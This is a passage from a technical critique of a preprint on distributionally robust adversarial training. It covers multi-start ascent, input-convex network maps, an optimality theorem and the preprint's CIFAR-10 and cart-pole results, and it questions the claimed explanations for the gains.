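In the two-hill example, the first reassignment sends both candidates to (1, −1), and ascent then moves both up the higher hill. The final reassignment makes the result cyclically monotone on the batch if the examples share a loss function. Comparing every example with every candidate takes on the order of B² operations per round.

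Sharing can help even if plain ascent wastes no transport. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues test this in a least-squares problem with a single uncertain number between −1 and 1. Plain ascent is monotone there, but the multi-start version does better under distribution shift. The squared error is convex in the uncertain number, so at a low γ each example's worst case is at one end of the range. An example that climbs to the less damaging end can jump to the other end if another example has reached it.

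The multi-start version can also do worse than plain ascent. Its first step may move an example to a point where the objective is initially higher, but ascent from there leads to a lower peak. Running ascent before the first reassignment would guarantee a result at least as good as plain ascent. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried that order and found that reassigning first consistently gave a smaller error.

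#### The global optimality theorem

Reassigning first also allows a theorem that holds for every γ > 0. It assumes that

- the examples are independent draws from a distribution with finite variance and a positive density everywhere in the feature space;
- the slope of the loss is at most G, and its gradient has Lipschitz constant L;
- the ascent step size is below 2/(L + 2γ).

Then, for any tolerance δ, multi-start ascent comes within δ of the adversary's best average penalised loss with probability at least

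1 − exp(−Bγδ/(6G²)) − (G²/(γδ))·exp(−(B − 1)p).

The number p is the smallest probability that a random example falls in a ball of radius √(δ/(L + 2γ)), over all such balls centred within a certain large distance of the origin.

The proof relies on the batch being large enough that nearly every example's best destination has another training example close to it. The first reassignment finds that neighbour, and later steps never lower the inner objective, so the result holds for any number of ascent steps.

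In high dimensions, this takes an infeasible amount of data, because small balls contain very little probability. With G = L = 1, γ = 0.25 (half the threshold), a mean squared feature length of 1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires a batch of at least 22,000 examples in two dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁸ in ten for 95 per cent confidence. The CIFAR-10 experiment uses a batch of 256 images, each with 3,072 dimensions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues acknowledge that the required batch grows exponentially with the dimension.

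The theorem thus gives no usable certificate for a batch of realistic size, because its probability bound is negative. Evaluating the bound would also require G, L and p, which are unknown for images and networks. The density assumption fails for pixel values, which have a fixed range. The user also cannot tell from the output how much higher the true maximum is.

### Maps built from convex networks

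Multi-start ascent must be rerun for every batch. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also train a neural network that represents the whole map T and can move images it was not trained on. They use the classical theorem that a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or, at corners, a subgradient). In one dimension, this means that the slope of a convex function never decreases.

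The network computes a convex function ψ of the image, and automatic differentiation gives T(x) = ∇ψ(x). To keep ψ convex, the weights from one hidden layer to the next are exponentials, and therefore positive, and the activations are convex and increasing. Direct connections from the image to each layer may have weights of either sign, because an affine function is convex whatever the signs of its weights. The last layer adds a quadratic term ½x·(D + AᵀA)x, where D is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. The number of rows of A is called the readout rank.

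For each training batch, the adversary takes 20 gradient steps on the weights of ψ to raise the average penalised loss. The classifier then takes one step to reduce its loss on the moved images. The map starts close to the identity, so the first adversarial images are close to the originals.

Increasing the readout rank from 256 to 512 adds 786,432 parameters, or 3,072 for each additional row of A. This implies that the map takes only the 3,072 pixel values as input, not the label. As in the logistic example, the map cannot make two images of different classes cross, even if crossing would raise the loss. Cyclical monotonicity across classes is not a property of the best attack, so resembling the best attack in this respect cannot be what makes this adversary effective in training.

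### Results on CIFAR-10

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these methods on a ResNet-18, a standard image network. They trained it on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, then for 50 more with each adversary, using γ = 30 for the penalised methods. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images and under AutoAttack, which could move each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Times are in seconds per epoch on four A100 GPUs.

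| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | not given |
| Map from an unconstrained network | 89.5 | 44.3 | 11,051 |
| Plain ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 1,320 |
| Sinkhorn | 90.0 | 49.6 | 6,241 |
| Pointwise, ε = 0.5 | 90.1 | 50.3 | 659 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao | 91.0 | 50.4 | 6,396 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4 | 54.5 | 3,612 |
| Map from a convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 4,037 |

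The convex-network map beats plain ascent by 8.9 points and pointwise training by 7.4, without losing accuracy on unperturbed images. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so test-set sampling does not explain the gains. The table gives one figure per method and does not show the spread between training runs.

The new methods are slow. At these rates, 50 epochs take about 56 hours with the convex network and 9 hours with pointwise training. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that only pointwise training is faster than the convex network, but in their table plain and multi-start ascent are also faster.

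Lowering γ in stages from 60 to 30, while keeping the map from one stage to the next, raised the convex network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 58.9 per cent. Increasing the number of adversary steps from 20 to 50 had almost the same effect, raising accuracy to 58.8 per cent.

All these figures are well below the accuracy of leading networks. In the 2023 tests by Bai and colleagues, networks from the RobustBench ranking kept an average accuracy of 75.8 per cent under pointwise attacks at the same Euclidean distance. Larger networks and additional training data may explain some of the gap, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they did not aim for a state-of-the-art training procedure. But a pointwise baseline of 50.3 per cent is easier to improve on, and the gain may be smaller with a stronger procedure. The results also come from a preprint by the inventors of the two winning methods.

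#### What could explain the gains

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute the improvement to better transport geometry, and the two methods with the smallest estimated Monge gaps are the most robust. But the estimates are tiny. Plain ascent has a gap of 0.0008, so the proven loss to the adversary is 30·0.0008 = 0.024. The Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao method has a gap seven times as large as plain ascent's but gives a slightly more robust network.

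The true gap for plain ascent may be zero. At γ = 30, a move of length 0.5 is worthwhile only if it raises the loss by at least 7.5, and a move of length 1 only if it raises the loss by at least 30, so useful moves are short. If every move is shorter than half the distance between the closest two images, each moved image is still closest to its own original, and no reassignment can reduce the transport cost. Two images at a distance of 2 differ by only 0.036 per pixel value in root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly all pairs of photographs differ by much more. The gap estimate that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe uses an entropy-smoothed distance and is only an upper bound, so a small positive value does not prove that any transport was wasted.

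For the same reason, multi-start ascent can rarely have moved a candidate from one image to another, so its advantage over plain ascent must come from something else. The difference in steps may explain it, since multi-start ascent took 30 steps of fixed size and plain ascent took 20 steps of adaptive size. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues searched over step sizes for each method, but a direct test would run plain ascent with the same 30 fixed-size steps and report the penalised loss that each adversary reached.

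The convex network's results depend heavily on its size. Under projected gradient attacks, which are somewhat weaker than AutoAttack, the smallest convex network gave 47.6 per cent with a readout rank of 16 and 58.1 with a rank of 512. The unconstrained network gave 50.3, so the smallest convex network was better only when its quadratic term had enough rows. The largest convex network gave 57.3 per cent at a rank of only 8, which contradicts Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' conclusion that extra width or depth cannot make up for a low rank.

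The table also does not give the achieved radius. All the penalised methods share γ = 30, but the adversaries may have moved the images by different average distances, and pointwise training had its own limit of 0.5. Some of the ranking may reflect differences in the size of the training perturbations.

#### Other kinds of shift

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also tested the robust networks on data that no attacker had altered. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the same classes, ordinary training reached 87.1 per cent accuracy and the convex-network map 82.6, the best of the robust methods. On images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, multi-start ascent averaged 83.2 per cent, the convex network 82.8, ordinary training 81.9 and plain ascent 79.2. Robustness to attacks therefore helped little or not at all with these changes in the data.

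A control task fits the theory better because it has no labels and only two uncertain quantities. The learner must balance a pole on a moving cart, and the adversary may change the pole's mass and length. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, capped at 1,000, for training at γ = 1.

| Training method | Original conditions | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 158 |
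| Sinkhorn | 246 | 183 |
| Plain ascent | 342 | 238 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao | 435 | 287 |
| Multi-start ascent | 570 | 340 |
| Map from a convex network | 829 | 473 |

In two dimensions, a batch of 64 examples covers the space reasonably well, so candidates from other examples can be useful starting points. The convex network and multi-start ascent also came first and second at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 in all seven test conditions. The standard errors are below 9 steps, but they measure variation between 1,000 trials of a trained controller, not between training runs.
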